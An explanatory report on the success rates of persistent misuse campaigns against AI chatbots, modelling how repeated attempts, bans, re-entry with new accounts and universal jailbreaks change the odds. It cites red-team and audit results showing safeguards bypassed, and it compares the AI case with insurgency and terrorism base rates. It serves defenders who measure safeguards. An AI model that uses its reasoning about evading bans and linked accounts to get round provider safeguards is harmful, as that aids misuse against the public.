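# How often persistent misuse campaigns against AI systems succeed

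## What is a persistent misuse campaign, and when has it succeeded?

A misuse campaign is a series of connected attempts by one actor to get help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a purpose that the system's provider forbids. A campaign is persistent when the actor keeps trying after being refused. Most providers are companies that run large language models on their own servers and sell access to them, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, groups the forbidden purposes into seven areas: hacking, covert influence on public opinion, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly training another model on Claude's outputs).

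Analysts who agree on every fact about persistent misuse campaigns can still publish very different success rates if they define "campaign" or "success" differently.

### What makes it a campaign

The closest existing concept is the *advanced persistent threat*, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as an adversary that has sophisticated expertise and significant resources, pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, and adapts to the defender's efforts to resist it. Duration, resources and adaptation apply unchanged to AI misuse, but expertise applies less well. Among the cases that Anthropic disclosed, a lone hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained attacks on many victims. Anthropic judged that this work would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Since a patient amateur can run a campaign, skill is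 better treated as a way campaigns differ than as a requirement for one.

AI services can also ban accounts, and an actor's return after losing an account is called re-entry. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports "recidivism" by an influence operation of likely Russian origin.

When an actor returns after a ban, it can be unclear whether the old campaign is continuing or a new one has begun. MITRE ATT&CK's *Campaigns*, a public catalogue of hacking operations, groups intrusions that share targets and objectives over a specific period. STIX Project's *Defining Campaigns vs Threat Actors* separates that time-bounded activity from the actor behind it, who may run several campaigns. By the same logic, an actor who returns after a ban is continuing the old campaign if the purpose is the same and starting another if the purpose is new. This distinction affects the success rate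 because it changes the number of campaigns counted. A group that loses its accounts five times and succeeds on the fifth return has succeeded in one campaign out of one if the original run and the returns count together, and one out of six if they count separately.

### The layers of protection

A provider can stop an actor before the first request. OpenAI, for example, does not allow access to its models from China. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, a Vietnamese guide to account closures, OpenAI can also disable an account whose owner fails to complete an identity check, and Anthropic can block accounts from unsupported regions.

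Once the actor has access, the model itself may decline dangerous requests, because its developer has trained it to. A second safeguard is a set of classifiers, which Anthropic describes as smaller automated AI systems that detect potentially harmful requests or outputs during a conversation. When a cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, the weaker Opus 4.8 handles it instead. Fallback of this kind happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, SecurityBrief Asia reported from the company's figures. Some of those sessions were benign, because Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary wide enough to catch harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. It calls this extra coverage a safety margin. A wider margin gives more reassurance but annoys more honest users, which limits how wide a provider can make it.

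Monitoring works more slowly. Staff and software review past activity for patterns that no single request would reveal, then ban the accounts involved. When Anthropic investigated an AI-assisted espionage operation in 2025, it banned accounts as it identified them over ten days. An actor with many accounts may therefore lose them one by one and keep working from the rest. OpenAI can also act against the same user's other accounts and detect new ones, according to a summary of its policy in The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*.

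Providers also restrict who can use their strongest capabilities. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards, not in the core model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model broadly but planned to limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

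Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth". Its own assessment is that no mechanism is perfect alone, but together they make the model "very difficult to misuse". Refusals and classifiers act on a request or a conversation, and a ban acts on an account. Only identity checks and the linking of accounts to one user act on the person, who can keep trying across conversations and accounts.

Some actors never face most of these layers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a trade in stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model. Someone using a stolen key looks like its legitimate owner. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, which summarizes a Google threat report, reports that underground services resell such unauthorized access. Anyone can also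 download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it with no provider checking requests, keeping logs or banning users.

### Five levels of success

Suppose six people use a commercial chatbot to write scam messages so they can steal from a regional bank's customers. The provider bans the group twice. The table shows five levels at which this hypothetical campaign could be considered a success.

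| Level | What it means | What happens to the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The actor can use the system | Succeeds: it returns on a third set of accounts |
| Bypass | A safeguard fails | Succeeds: the model refuses most requests but answers some |
| Assistance | The output is useful | Succeeds: it has 500 convincing messages in a language none of the six speaks |
| Effect | Something happens in the world | Fails: the bank's mail filter stops every message |
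| Goal | The actor gets what the campaign was for | Fails: no money moves |

A safety engineer at the AI company would record a failure of the safeguards, even though the bank's fraud department would record nothing. Past the third level, the outcome depends on things the AI provider doesn't control, such as mail filters, police work, the victims' caution and the ring's competence.

Real campaigns split in the same way, though less cleanly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes, among others, a group that probably worked for Chinese provincial governments and used ChatGPT despite the regional block. The model refused to write inflammatory attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it did write comments blaming data centers for higher electricity bills, which the group posted on X. Most of the posts that OpenAI found drew little or no engagement.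 Strictly, a published post is an effect even if almost nobody reads it, but an analyst who accepts that will count nearly every influence operation as a success, so it matters to set the smallest acceptable effect before counting starts.

The fifth level, the actor's goal, is also hard to score, because outsiders often don't know what the actor wanted. The hacking group APT41 compromised at least six US state government networks in 2021 and 2022, but MITRE ATT&CK lists the campaign's goals as unknown, so nobody can score it at this level. Occasionally the goal is on record. One criminal group that Anthropic tracked was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole working API keys from an AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never reached the model.

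None of the five levels measures uplift, which is what an actor achieves with AI beyond what it would have achieved without it. Anthropic breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. If a ring would have robbed the bank anyway, using a hired translator for its messages, it can reach its goal with hardly any uplift.

Most disagreement about "success rates" comes from mixing these levels, as a 2026 dispute shows. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators from the audit office of the US Congress covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help in planning attacks. All four platforms' safeguards responded, but the investigators got past them, and each platform supplied usable information in under 12 hours. The success rate for both bypass and assistance was therefore four out of four. GAO also concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused grave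 harm, as quoted in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That conclusion is about effect, which nobody tested. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) noted that GAO itself accepted that a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied.

The companies' objections concerned still other levels. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search, which concerns uplift. OpenAI argued that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own, which concerns assistance. Even if both objections are right, GAO's finding that the safeguards failed can still hold.

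### Base rates and the unit of counting

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that had a given outcome. If 12 of 60 comparable campaigns reached their goal, the base rate is 20 percent, and an estimate for the sixty-first should start there before anyone considers its details. The rate depends on which past cases we choose to count as comparable, called the reference class. The bank ring could be grouped with all phishing operations, all frauds by small groups, or all misuse campaigns against AI systems, and these classes will probably give three different rates. A narrower class may leave out cases that are little like the new one, but it may also contain only four cases.

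GAO's four tests are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if they had been independent random draws, which they were not, four successes in four trials would fit any true rate from about 40 percent upward (the standard 95 percent interval). The disclosed AI cases are more numerous but hand-picked, which is why this report also looks at insurgencies, terrorism and ordinary hacking.

The success rate also depends on whether each attempt or each campaign counts as one case. In the ChatGPT part of GAO's work, OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and, according to MeriTalk, said the model refused many requests or offered something safer. The success rate was well under 100 percent per attempt, but one out of one per campaign. A persistent actor can try many times, so a low success rate per attempt can still produce a high success rate per campaign.

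Rates per target can instead understate a campaign's success. In the SolarWinds operation, which the US and UK governments attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hackers hid malicious code in a routine software update. The update affected about 18,000 customers, and the attackers broke further into the systems of "a much smaller number". The operation had a very low success rate per target, but as a campaign it clearly succeeded at the level of effect, since its victims included government bodies.

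The number of accounts is an especially misleading measure of AI misuse because one campaign can use thousands. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba ran a single distillation campaign from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. If Anthropic had banned 3,400 of 3,500 such accounts, it could have reported a 97 percent success rate while the campaign continued from the remaining 100. Companies also publish their tallies in different units. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic dataset of 832 banned accounts, whereas OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 "networks" since February 2024. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how many accounts each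 network held.

### Unseen cases and unfinished cases

Every available dataset leaves out successes that nobody detected and failures that nobody reported. The first omission lowers the measured success rate, and the second raises it. Suppose that 100 campaigns run in a year and 30 reach their goal, a true success rate of 30 percent. The provider detects 40 of the failures but only 10 of the successes, because better operators are better at hiding. Its internal records therefore show a success rate of 20 percent. It then publishes the cases most useful to other defenders, which are all 10 detected successes and 10 of the failures. The success rate among the published cases is 50 percent.

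Providers acknowledge that they select the cases they report. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Detection can also depend on luck and on outsiders. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Campaigns that use open-weight models leave no provider logs to search.

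GAO's tests provide rare evidence about undetected campaigns, because someone outside the companies knew about every campaign in the tests. All four produced usable plans. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK. Two others removed parts of chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether safety measures or errors were responsible. A company may notice a campaign without visibly acting on it, and four tests are too few to establish a detection rate. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a provider's list of known campaigns is close to complete.

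Unfinished cases, which statisticians call censored, are campaigns still running when they are counted. For example, MITRE ATT&CK lists Operation CuckooBees, an industrial espionage campaign active since at least 2019, as still ongoing in May 2022. It would be wrong to count it as a failure when its final result wasn't known. But leaving out unfinished campaigns can also distort the success rate, making it too high if successes tend to come early and failures drag on, or too low if successes take years. It is better to report a range. With 4 successes, 10 failures and 6 campaigns still running, the eventual success rate lies between 4 in 20 and 10 in 20, or 20 to 50 percent. The finished cases alone would give 29 percent, which hides that uncertainty.

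It is often unclear whether an AI misuse campaign has ended. Providers usually report that they "disrupted" an operation, meaning they closed its accounts. The actor can still use material obtained earlier, and its effects may appear months later. OpenAI observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work. An actor who disappears from one provider's logs may have given up, finished the job or switched to a competitor's model, and the provider cannot tell which from those logs alone.

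## How does persistence change the odds?

A common claim in security is that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists it among nine arguments that hacking favors the attacker, alongside nine that it favors the defender. The claim rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

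1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, 10 attempts give the actor a chance of just under 10 percent, 100 attempts give 63 percent, and 299 give 95 percent. Lohn points out that if AI lets attackers try more often, defenders must lower p just to keep the number of intrusions constant. When p is small, defenders facing ten times as many attempts must make it about ten times smaller.

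The formula applies to an actor who never gets caught, whose earlier failures don't help predict the next attempt, and who needs to succeed at only one step, once. Few misuse campaigns meet all three conditions, and each unmet condition changes the odds.

### The race against a ban

Suppose each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability s, it gets the account banned with probability d, or neither happens and the actor tries again. The third outcome only postpones the result, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

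s / (s + d)

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding (s) and a 9 percent chance of getting the actor banned (d), the actor succeeds before being banned 10 percent of the time, and the campaign lasts ten attempts on average. Without bans, the actor could keep trying until it succeeded.

Only the ratio of s to d matters here. If a provider made successes and bans both ten times rarer, the actor's chance of success would still be 10 percent, but reaching either outcome would take ten times as long. Either halving s or doubling d would lower that chance to about 5 percent. A provider that cannot improve its model's refusals can therefore get the same protection from better detection, though this would probably make the service somewhat worse for honest users.

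But if the actor returns under an identity that the provider cannot connect to the old one, the actor has the same 10 percent chance of success again. Over 20 independent identities, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

Returning can also fail. Call the chance of success per identity q and the chance of getting back in after each ban r. If the actor keeps returning until it either succeeds or fails to get back in, its overall chance is q / (1 − r(1 − q)). With q at 10 percent, the results are:

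| Chance of getting back in after each ban | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

The ease of re-entry therefore matters greatly, and most of the difference is near the bottom of the table. Increasing the share of returns that identity checks stop from 1 to 10 percent cuts the actor's chance of success from 92 to 53 percent. Increasing it from 50 to 100 percent lowers that chance by only 8 points.

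Linking accounts has a similar effect. Suppose an actor holds 20 accounts and the provider can link them in groups of five, so that banning one account removes its whole group. The actor then has four chances to succeed before a ban instead of 20, and its overall probability of success falls from 88 to 34 percent.

### Attempts that fail together

The 88 percent figure assumes that each new identity brings an independent chance of success. In practice, the same people often return to the same model with the same methods, so whatever stopped them before may stop them again.

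Suppose that half of all systems are weak against a particular actor, so that each identity it uses has a 20 percent chance of success, and the other half are immune. The average chance per identity is still 10 percent. With 20 identities, the actor would succeed almost 99 percent of the time against a weak system but never against an immune one, so its overall chance is only about 49 percent. Even a thousand identities could not raise that above 50 percent. If the first ten identities fail, the system is probably immune, and the eleventh has only about a 2 percent chance of success.

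In Lohn's thought experiment, the same assumption decides the outcome. A strong defensive AI has found and blocked a million attack techniques, and a weaker offensive AI has found only a thousand. If the two draw their techniques at random from a large pool, the attacker may well have one that the defender missed, and it needs only one. But if the stronger system finds everything the weaker one finds, all of the attacker's techniques are already blocked.

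Published tests of *prompt injection* show how far real systems depart from independence. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material, such as an email, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The victim is the agent's user, so this differs from a misuse campaign, but the tests show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. The table compares results for three Claude models with the formula's predictions, which are based on the success rate of a single attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures (working through a graphical interface, without added safeguards) from VentureBeat, and the Fable 5 figures from Anthropic.

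| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Observed success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 9% |

The formula's estimate is only slightly too high for small numbers of attempts. By 100 attempts it is far too high, because the easy cases have already succeeded and the hard ones remain.

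A test of Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026 shows the hard cases directly. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Overall, 9.26 percent of its attempts succeeded, yet nine scenarios never fell. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance, a given scenario would have survived all 200 about four times in a billion. (The older Opus 4.8, the fallback model, handled 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response, so the rate mostly reflects that model's weaknesses.)

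Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks, and it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios, including at least seven of the nine that had withstood the first attacker. Both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test, an advantage that Anthropic notes real attackers typically lack. Still, an actor who returns with better methods can have a real chance of success where it previously had none.

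Similar results appear for *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that average success grows much more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if every request had the same chance p of working on every attempt. With a fixed p, doubling the number of attempts squares the share of failures, so if 10 percent of requests have not yet worked, 1 percent will remain. The findings fit a power law, in which each doubling removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures once most requests have worked. With an illustrative exponent of one half, 10 percent would fall to about 7. A mixture of easy and very hard requests can produce this pattern even if every attempt at a given request is independent.

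Returns diminish more slowly when the attacker is more inventive. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models the search for software vulnerabilities with a discovery rate proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts so far and a larger α means that new finds dry up sooner. Based on earlier experiments, the paper uses an α between 2 and 4 for simple software that bombards a program with altered inputs. For the combined participants in a scheme that pays people to report flaws, α was about 0.4. The total number of discoveries levels off when α is above 1 but keeps growing when it is below 1, and in the model people were still finding flaws after ten years. By analogy, a misuse campaign that repeats one method will probably exhaust it, but one that hires new staff or buys new methods may not run out of ways to succeed.

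### Several stages in a row

Most campaigns need more than one thing to go right. If a campaign has an 80 percent chance of gaining access, the first of the five levels of success, and the same chance of moving from each level to the next, it reaches its goal, the fifth level, only 33 percent of the time (0.8^5). Lohn describes a similar problem for network intruders, who may have to communicate with a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus, and extract data without triggering anomaly detection. One exception was the Heartbleed flaw, which let attackers read other users' private information directly from exposed servers, with few further defenses to overcome.

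Safeguards have a larger effect when a harmful process has more steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its classifier safeguards, models such a process as many independent, equally difficult steps. Under this model, the safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. For example, halving the chance of success at each of ten steps makes the whole process 1,024 times less likely to succeed. The paper presents the model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

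Persistence can undo much of this protection if the actor keeps its earlier progress after a failure. An actor that has an 80 percent chance of passing each of five stages on any try, and gets three tries per stage, completes the chain 96 percent of the time. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, three tries at the whole chain give it only a 70 percent chance. A ban that also deprives an actor of its saved work is therefore more effective than one that only removes its login, but a provider can rarely delete what an actor has already copied.

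Shared weaknesses hurt an actor who makes repeated tries at one target, but they help an actor who must get through several stages. A *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, may get an actor past every refusal in a long process. Suppose each of five requests has an 80 percent chance of being answered. The chance of getting all five answered is 33 percent if the requests are independent, but 80 percent if they all succeed or fail together. In the second case, treating the steps as independent would make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

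### When more attempts hurt the attacker

In some campaigns, an alarm at any point can undo an earlier success, so extra attempts eventually lower the odds. In Lohn and Jackson's model of phishing, for example, an attacker sends deceptive emails to an organization's staff and succeeds if at least one person falls for a message, nobody reports any, and the detection software flags none.

If an attacker sends N messages, the repeated-attempt formula gives the chance that someone clicks as 1 − (1 − c)^N, where c is the chance of a click per message. The chance that no alarm goes off is (1 − a)^N, where a is the chance that a given message alerts a person, the software or both. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an undetected intrusion. The first factor rises with every message and the second falls, so there is a number of messages that maximizes this chance.

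Lohn and Jackson ran the model for three cases. In the first, people write the emails and c is 3 percent. In the second, an AI writes them as effectively as a person who tailors each email to its recipient (spear-phishing), so c rises to 30 percent and people report the emails less often. The third adds detection software that catches a quarter of the emails.

| Modelled case | Clicks per message | Human alerts per message | Machine alerts per message | Best number of messages | Undetected intrusion |
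|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI-written messages | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | about 84% |
| AI-written messages, better detection | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Without AI, sending 100 messages instead of 26 would raise the chance of a click to 95 percent, but the chance of an undetected intrusion would fall to about 8 percent. AI helps this attacker mainly by making persistence less necessary. Nine good messages work better than any number of mediocre ones, and sending so few is less likely to raise an alarm.

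These are all modelled figures from 2022, not measurements of real campaigns. The authors chose plausible inputs to show how the outcome shifts with the inputs, and they warn that the uncertainty is too great for precise projections. They also assume that messages are independent and that one alert lets the defenders find every other message. If the messages resemble one another, each extra one adds less to the chance of a click. If defenders miss some messages after an alert, sending many is less risky than the model implies.

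The results also depend on the attacker sending a fixed batch of emails. With the first case's inputs, an attacker who sent one email at a time, saw the result at once and stopped at the first click would get in undetected about 54 percent of the time, nearly twice the rate for the best batch. Someone misusing a chatbot is closer to this attacker, because they see each answer before sending the next request. The race formula therefore fits AI misuse better than the phishing model does, unless the provider can still act on a success it discovers later.

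### When one success is not enough

Lohn accepts that a single successful campaign achieves many of an attacker's goals, and that each failure does the attacker little harm unless it reveals techniques or infrastructure they will need again. A thief who copies a customer database, for example, still has the data after being expelled the next day.

An attacker who wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed many times, Lohn argues, if the defenders repeatedly discover and expel the intruder. If the chance of getting back in is p each time, the chance of surviving n expulsions is p^n, which falls with each expulsion. An intruder with an 80 percent chance of getting back in each time has only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten expulsions. Deadlines also help the defender. If the attacker needs a result before a crisis ends, a few defensive successes may cause enough delay to prevent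 it.

The same distinction applies to AI misuse. The ring that wanted 500 scam messages could get them all in one good session, and a later ban would not take them away. An influence operation that uses a model to write new comments every day needs continuing access, so repeated bans can wear it down even if each return is fairly easy. Illicit distillation falls between these cases because the data accumulate. Each account collects some data before the provider bans it, so bans reduce the total, but there is no single moment at which the campaign succeeds or fails. A provider would learn more from the total volume of data taken than from any probability of success.

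### What a provider would have to measure

To use the race formula, a provider needs s and d for the same kind of actor. Measuring both in one test is awkward, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the work. In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, it notifies them and adds time to their score. In a separate "ban evaluation", another team tries to get past the identity checks to establish how much time each ban should add. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that the testers cannot use. This produces a curve for each tester relating the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

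Expressing bans as lost time works well when an actor can always get back in after a delay. It works less well if some actors never return, because the provider then also needs r, the share of bans that an actor overcomes. Observations of real actors can help estimate r, but unnoticed returns will make the estimate too low.

Measuring correlation requires results broken down by tester, request and attempt, because an average success rate of 10 percent fits both the actor with an 88 percent chance over 20 identities and the one with 49 percent. Clymer and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of their risk model, where an "attempt" means at least two weeks of effort by a novice, which is closer to a whole campaign. They acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, though they think all can be made conservative. Independence is especially doubtful once people start sharing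 jailbreaks, which Clymer and colleagues expect after a model's release, because one person's discovery then raises everyone's chances.

Repeated attempts can also inflate the measured success rate by giving the grader more chances to make a mistake. If an automated grader wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, 200 attempts at a request the model never really fulfills will produce at least one false success 87 percent of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found a large effect of this kind. When the researchers repeated the same requests many times without changing them, the apparent success rate was 100 percent using a check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent using another language model as the grader, and about 42 percent in an informal manual review. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks,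 so a success rate measured at one number of attempts is not a reliable estimate of the rate at another. The paper recommends publishing records of individual attempts and failure rates for different numbers of attempts.

Finally, a provider would need to know how long actors keep going. If each identity has an independent 10 percent chance of success, an actor who would quit after three bans has a 27 percent chance of succeeding, and one who would quit after twelve has a 72 percent chance. Tests of safeguards cannot measure how long real actors would persist, because paid testers stop when the test ends.

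## How often do insurgent and terrorist campaigns win?

Insurgents and terrorist groups often keep going for ten years or more, unlike the people paid to test AI safeguards. Researchers have recorded how hundreds of insurgent and terrorist campaigns ended. Published success rates range from under 5 percent to over 50 percent, mostly because researchers differed in what they counted as a case and what they accepted as a win.

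### Wars against governments

*How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examines 89 insurgencies that began between 1934 and 2004. The report comes from RAND, a US research organization that does much of its work for the military.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all 89 | Share of the 73 finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government won | 28 | 31% | 38% |
| Insurgents won | 26 | 29% | 36% |
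| Mixed | 19 | 21% | 26% |
| Ongoing or inconclusive | 16 | 18% | n/a |

Insurgents won 48 percent of the wars that had a clear winner. If we count every mixed ending as an insurgent success, they won 62 percent of the finished wars. Their success rate across the same 89 wars therefore ranges from 29 to 62 percent, depending on how we count.

RAND counted an insurgency as a win if it overthrew the government, took independent territory, or achieved another dramatic political success, such as a marked recognition of minority rights. It counted the ending as mixed if the government survived but made some concessions. One researcher judged each case, and RAND acknowledged that other analysts might disagree about particular wars.

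Deciding who won can be a close call, as it was in Algeria and Kenya. France had apparently beaten the Algerian rebels in the 1950s, and Britain had suppressed Kenya's Mau Mau revolt well before 1959. Both countries still became independent, Algeria in 1962 and Kenya in 1963. RAND recorded an insurgent victory in Algeria but a government victory in Kenya. Changing either result would move the overall rate by only about a percentage point, but a dataset can contain many such cases.

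The choice of which wars to count matters more. RAND started from a list of 127 conflicts by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin. Each had killed at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year, with at least 100 dead on each side. RAND then removed 51 conflicts, many of them closer to coups, because they had little in common with the insurgencies it wanted to understand, and added 13 others.

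A group that has fought a war on that scale has already outlasted most would-be insurgencies. This explains why RAND can state that "most insurgencies fail" in a study with 26 insurgent wins and 28 losses. RAND warns that leaving out movements that died early may bias its results. If two movements had collapsed early for each of the 89 that qualified, insurgents would have won 26 of 267 attempts, or about 10 percent.

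The threshold also makes it less surprising that weak insurgencies won 50 percent of the cases with a clear winner, about the same as insurgencies in general. A weak movement that reaches 1,000 deaths probably has something else in its favor, such as an incompetent government, so the finding doesn't show that strength is unimportant.

Insurgents' chances of winning depended heavily on their aims. Those fighting for independence from a colonial power or for majority rule almost always won once their campaigns were under way, while those fighting to secede from an existing state failed more often than they succeeded. An overall rate of 36 percent is therefore a poor estimate for either kind of war.

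### Does lasting longer help?

The median insurgency in RAND's study lasted ten years. Governments did slightly better as time passed, though RAND describes the relationship as weak. Rebels and soldiers commonly believe the opposite, that insurgents win if they survive because the government will eventually tire.

Under the race formula from the previous section, a campaign that is still running has the same chance of eventually winning as it had at the beginning. This can be checked against RAND's table of how many insurgencies were still running after each number of years, and the figures fit fairly well for the first decade. Insurgents won 36 percent of all the finished wars and 35 percent of the 37 that lasted more than ten years. They won only 25 percent of those that lasted more than twenty, but there were just 12 such wars, so a single different outcome would change the rate by 8 points.

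So persistence kept these insurgents fighting but did not improve their odds from that point on. There are exceptions in both directions. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers had won semiautonomous rule over part of the country by 2002, 26 years into the conflict by RAND's dating. They kept attacking, the army reorganized, and by 2009 it had destroyed their military wing. An analyst scoring the campaign in 2002 would probably have called it at least a partial success.

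### A second count of the same wars

RAND's later study, *Paths to Victory* (2013), covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended between World War II and 2010. Christopher Paul and his coauthors set aside 12 of them, including Algeria and Kenya, because they thought broader historical forces had decided the outcomes. Nearly all 12 were wars against colonial rule or apartheid. They also dropped the mixed category and counted each mixed outcome as a win for the side that came out better.

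Under these rules, the insurgents won 31 of the remaining 59 wars, or 53 percent. The earlier study found 36 percent, even though it included many anticolonial wars, which insurgents usually won, that the authors later removed. The share rose mainly because the authors now assigned each mixed ending to one side or the other and excluded ongoing wars.

The later study, *Paths to Victory*, supports the earlier one on timing. Government victories took a median of 11 years and insurgent victories slightly less than 8. But *Paths to Victory* includes an earlier set of 30 cases, which RAND had drawn from a list made for a previous counterinsurgency study, and most of its wars are also among the earlier study's 89. Because the two studies are not independent, their agreement mainly shows that different RAND researchers read the same history in similar ways.

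The 2013 project also produced a scorecard, which takes the number of good factors present in how a government fights, out of 15, and subtracts the number of bad ones, out of 11. In all 59 cases, governments with positive scores had won and those with negative scores had lost. *Counterinsurgency Scorecard* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) then used a panel of experts to score Afghanistan as it stood in early 2013. It got +2, level with the lowest-scoring governments that had won, but the Taliban took Kabul in 2021.

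The authors had rightly warned that a perfect fit to past wars did not guarantee good predictions, and that conditions might change when foreign troops left. Researchers who choose and score factors after the wars end can separate winners from losers far more easily than anyone can during the fighting.

### Terrorist groups

Terrorist groups win much less often than insurgencies do. In *How Terrorist Groups End*, Jones and Libicki (2008) examined 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. They defined terrorism as politically motivated violence by non-state organizations against noncombatants, meant to intimidate. The dataset has no minimum death toll, so it includes many small failures of the kind missing from RAND's set of insurgencies.

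For their main results they used 268 groups that had ended and whose members had mostly given up terrorism:

| Main reason the group ended | Share of 268 |
|---|---|
| It joined the political process | 43% |
| Police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It achieved its goals | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Ten percent of 268 is about 27 groups. That is about 4 percent of all 648 groups, many of which were still active, and about 7 percent of the roughly 400 that had ended in any way. The other groups in the 400 had splintered, with their members joining other terrorist groups or founding new ones. Jones and Libicki left these out of the 268 because the terrorism continued after the group ended.

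The 43 percent that turned to politics are harder to classify as wins or losses. Many had narrow goals, which makes a settlement with the government easier, and some must have got part of what they wanted. Others gained nothing obvious, such as a French left-wing group that briefly used terrorism to protest the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and then went back to nonviolence. Even assuming that none of the groups broken by police or soldiers gained anything, the share that gained something could be from 10 to 53 percent.

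Size explains much of the gap in success rates between terrorist groups and insurgencies. Jones and Libicki found that groups with more than 10,000 members won more than 25 percent of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Groups that became involved in an insurgency also won 25 percent of the time, and nearly half of them negotiated a settlement. Small terrorist groups and rebel armies therefore belong in different reference classes, even if they share some tactics.

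*How Terrorist Groups End* found that none of the religious groups that had ended had won, and concluded that al-Qaeda's chance of overthrowing any government was close to zero. This inference depends heavily on which groups are in the sample. RAND's study of insurgencies counts the Afghan mujahideen, who certainly had religious motives, as successful.

In *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), Audrey Kurth Cronin looked at about 450 groups and found that fewer than 5 percent had achieved their aims. This is similar to the broadest version of the Jones and Libicki figure.

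### Groups and their objectives

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) counted policy objectives rather than groups. He identified 42 objectives among the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. The groups had achieved three of these objectives, or 7 percent.

The Middle East Forum's *Does terrorism work, meaning, does it achieve its perpetrators' objectives?* credits two of these successes to Hezbollah, one for expelling a multinational peacekeeping force from Lebanon in 1984 and the other against Israel. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of territory in Sri Lanka. The Tigers later lost both that territory and the war, so the same count today would give two successes out of 42, or 5 percent.

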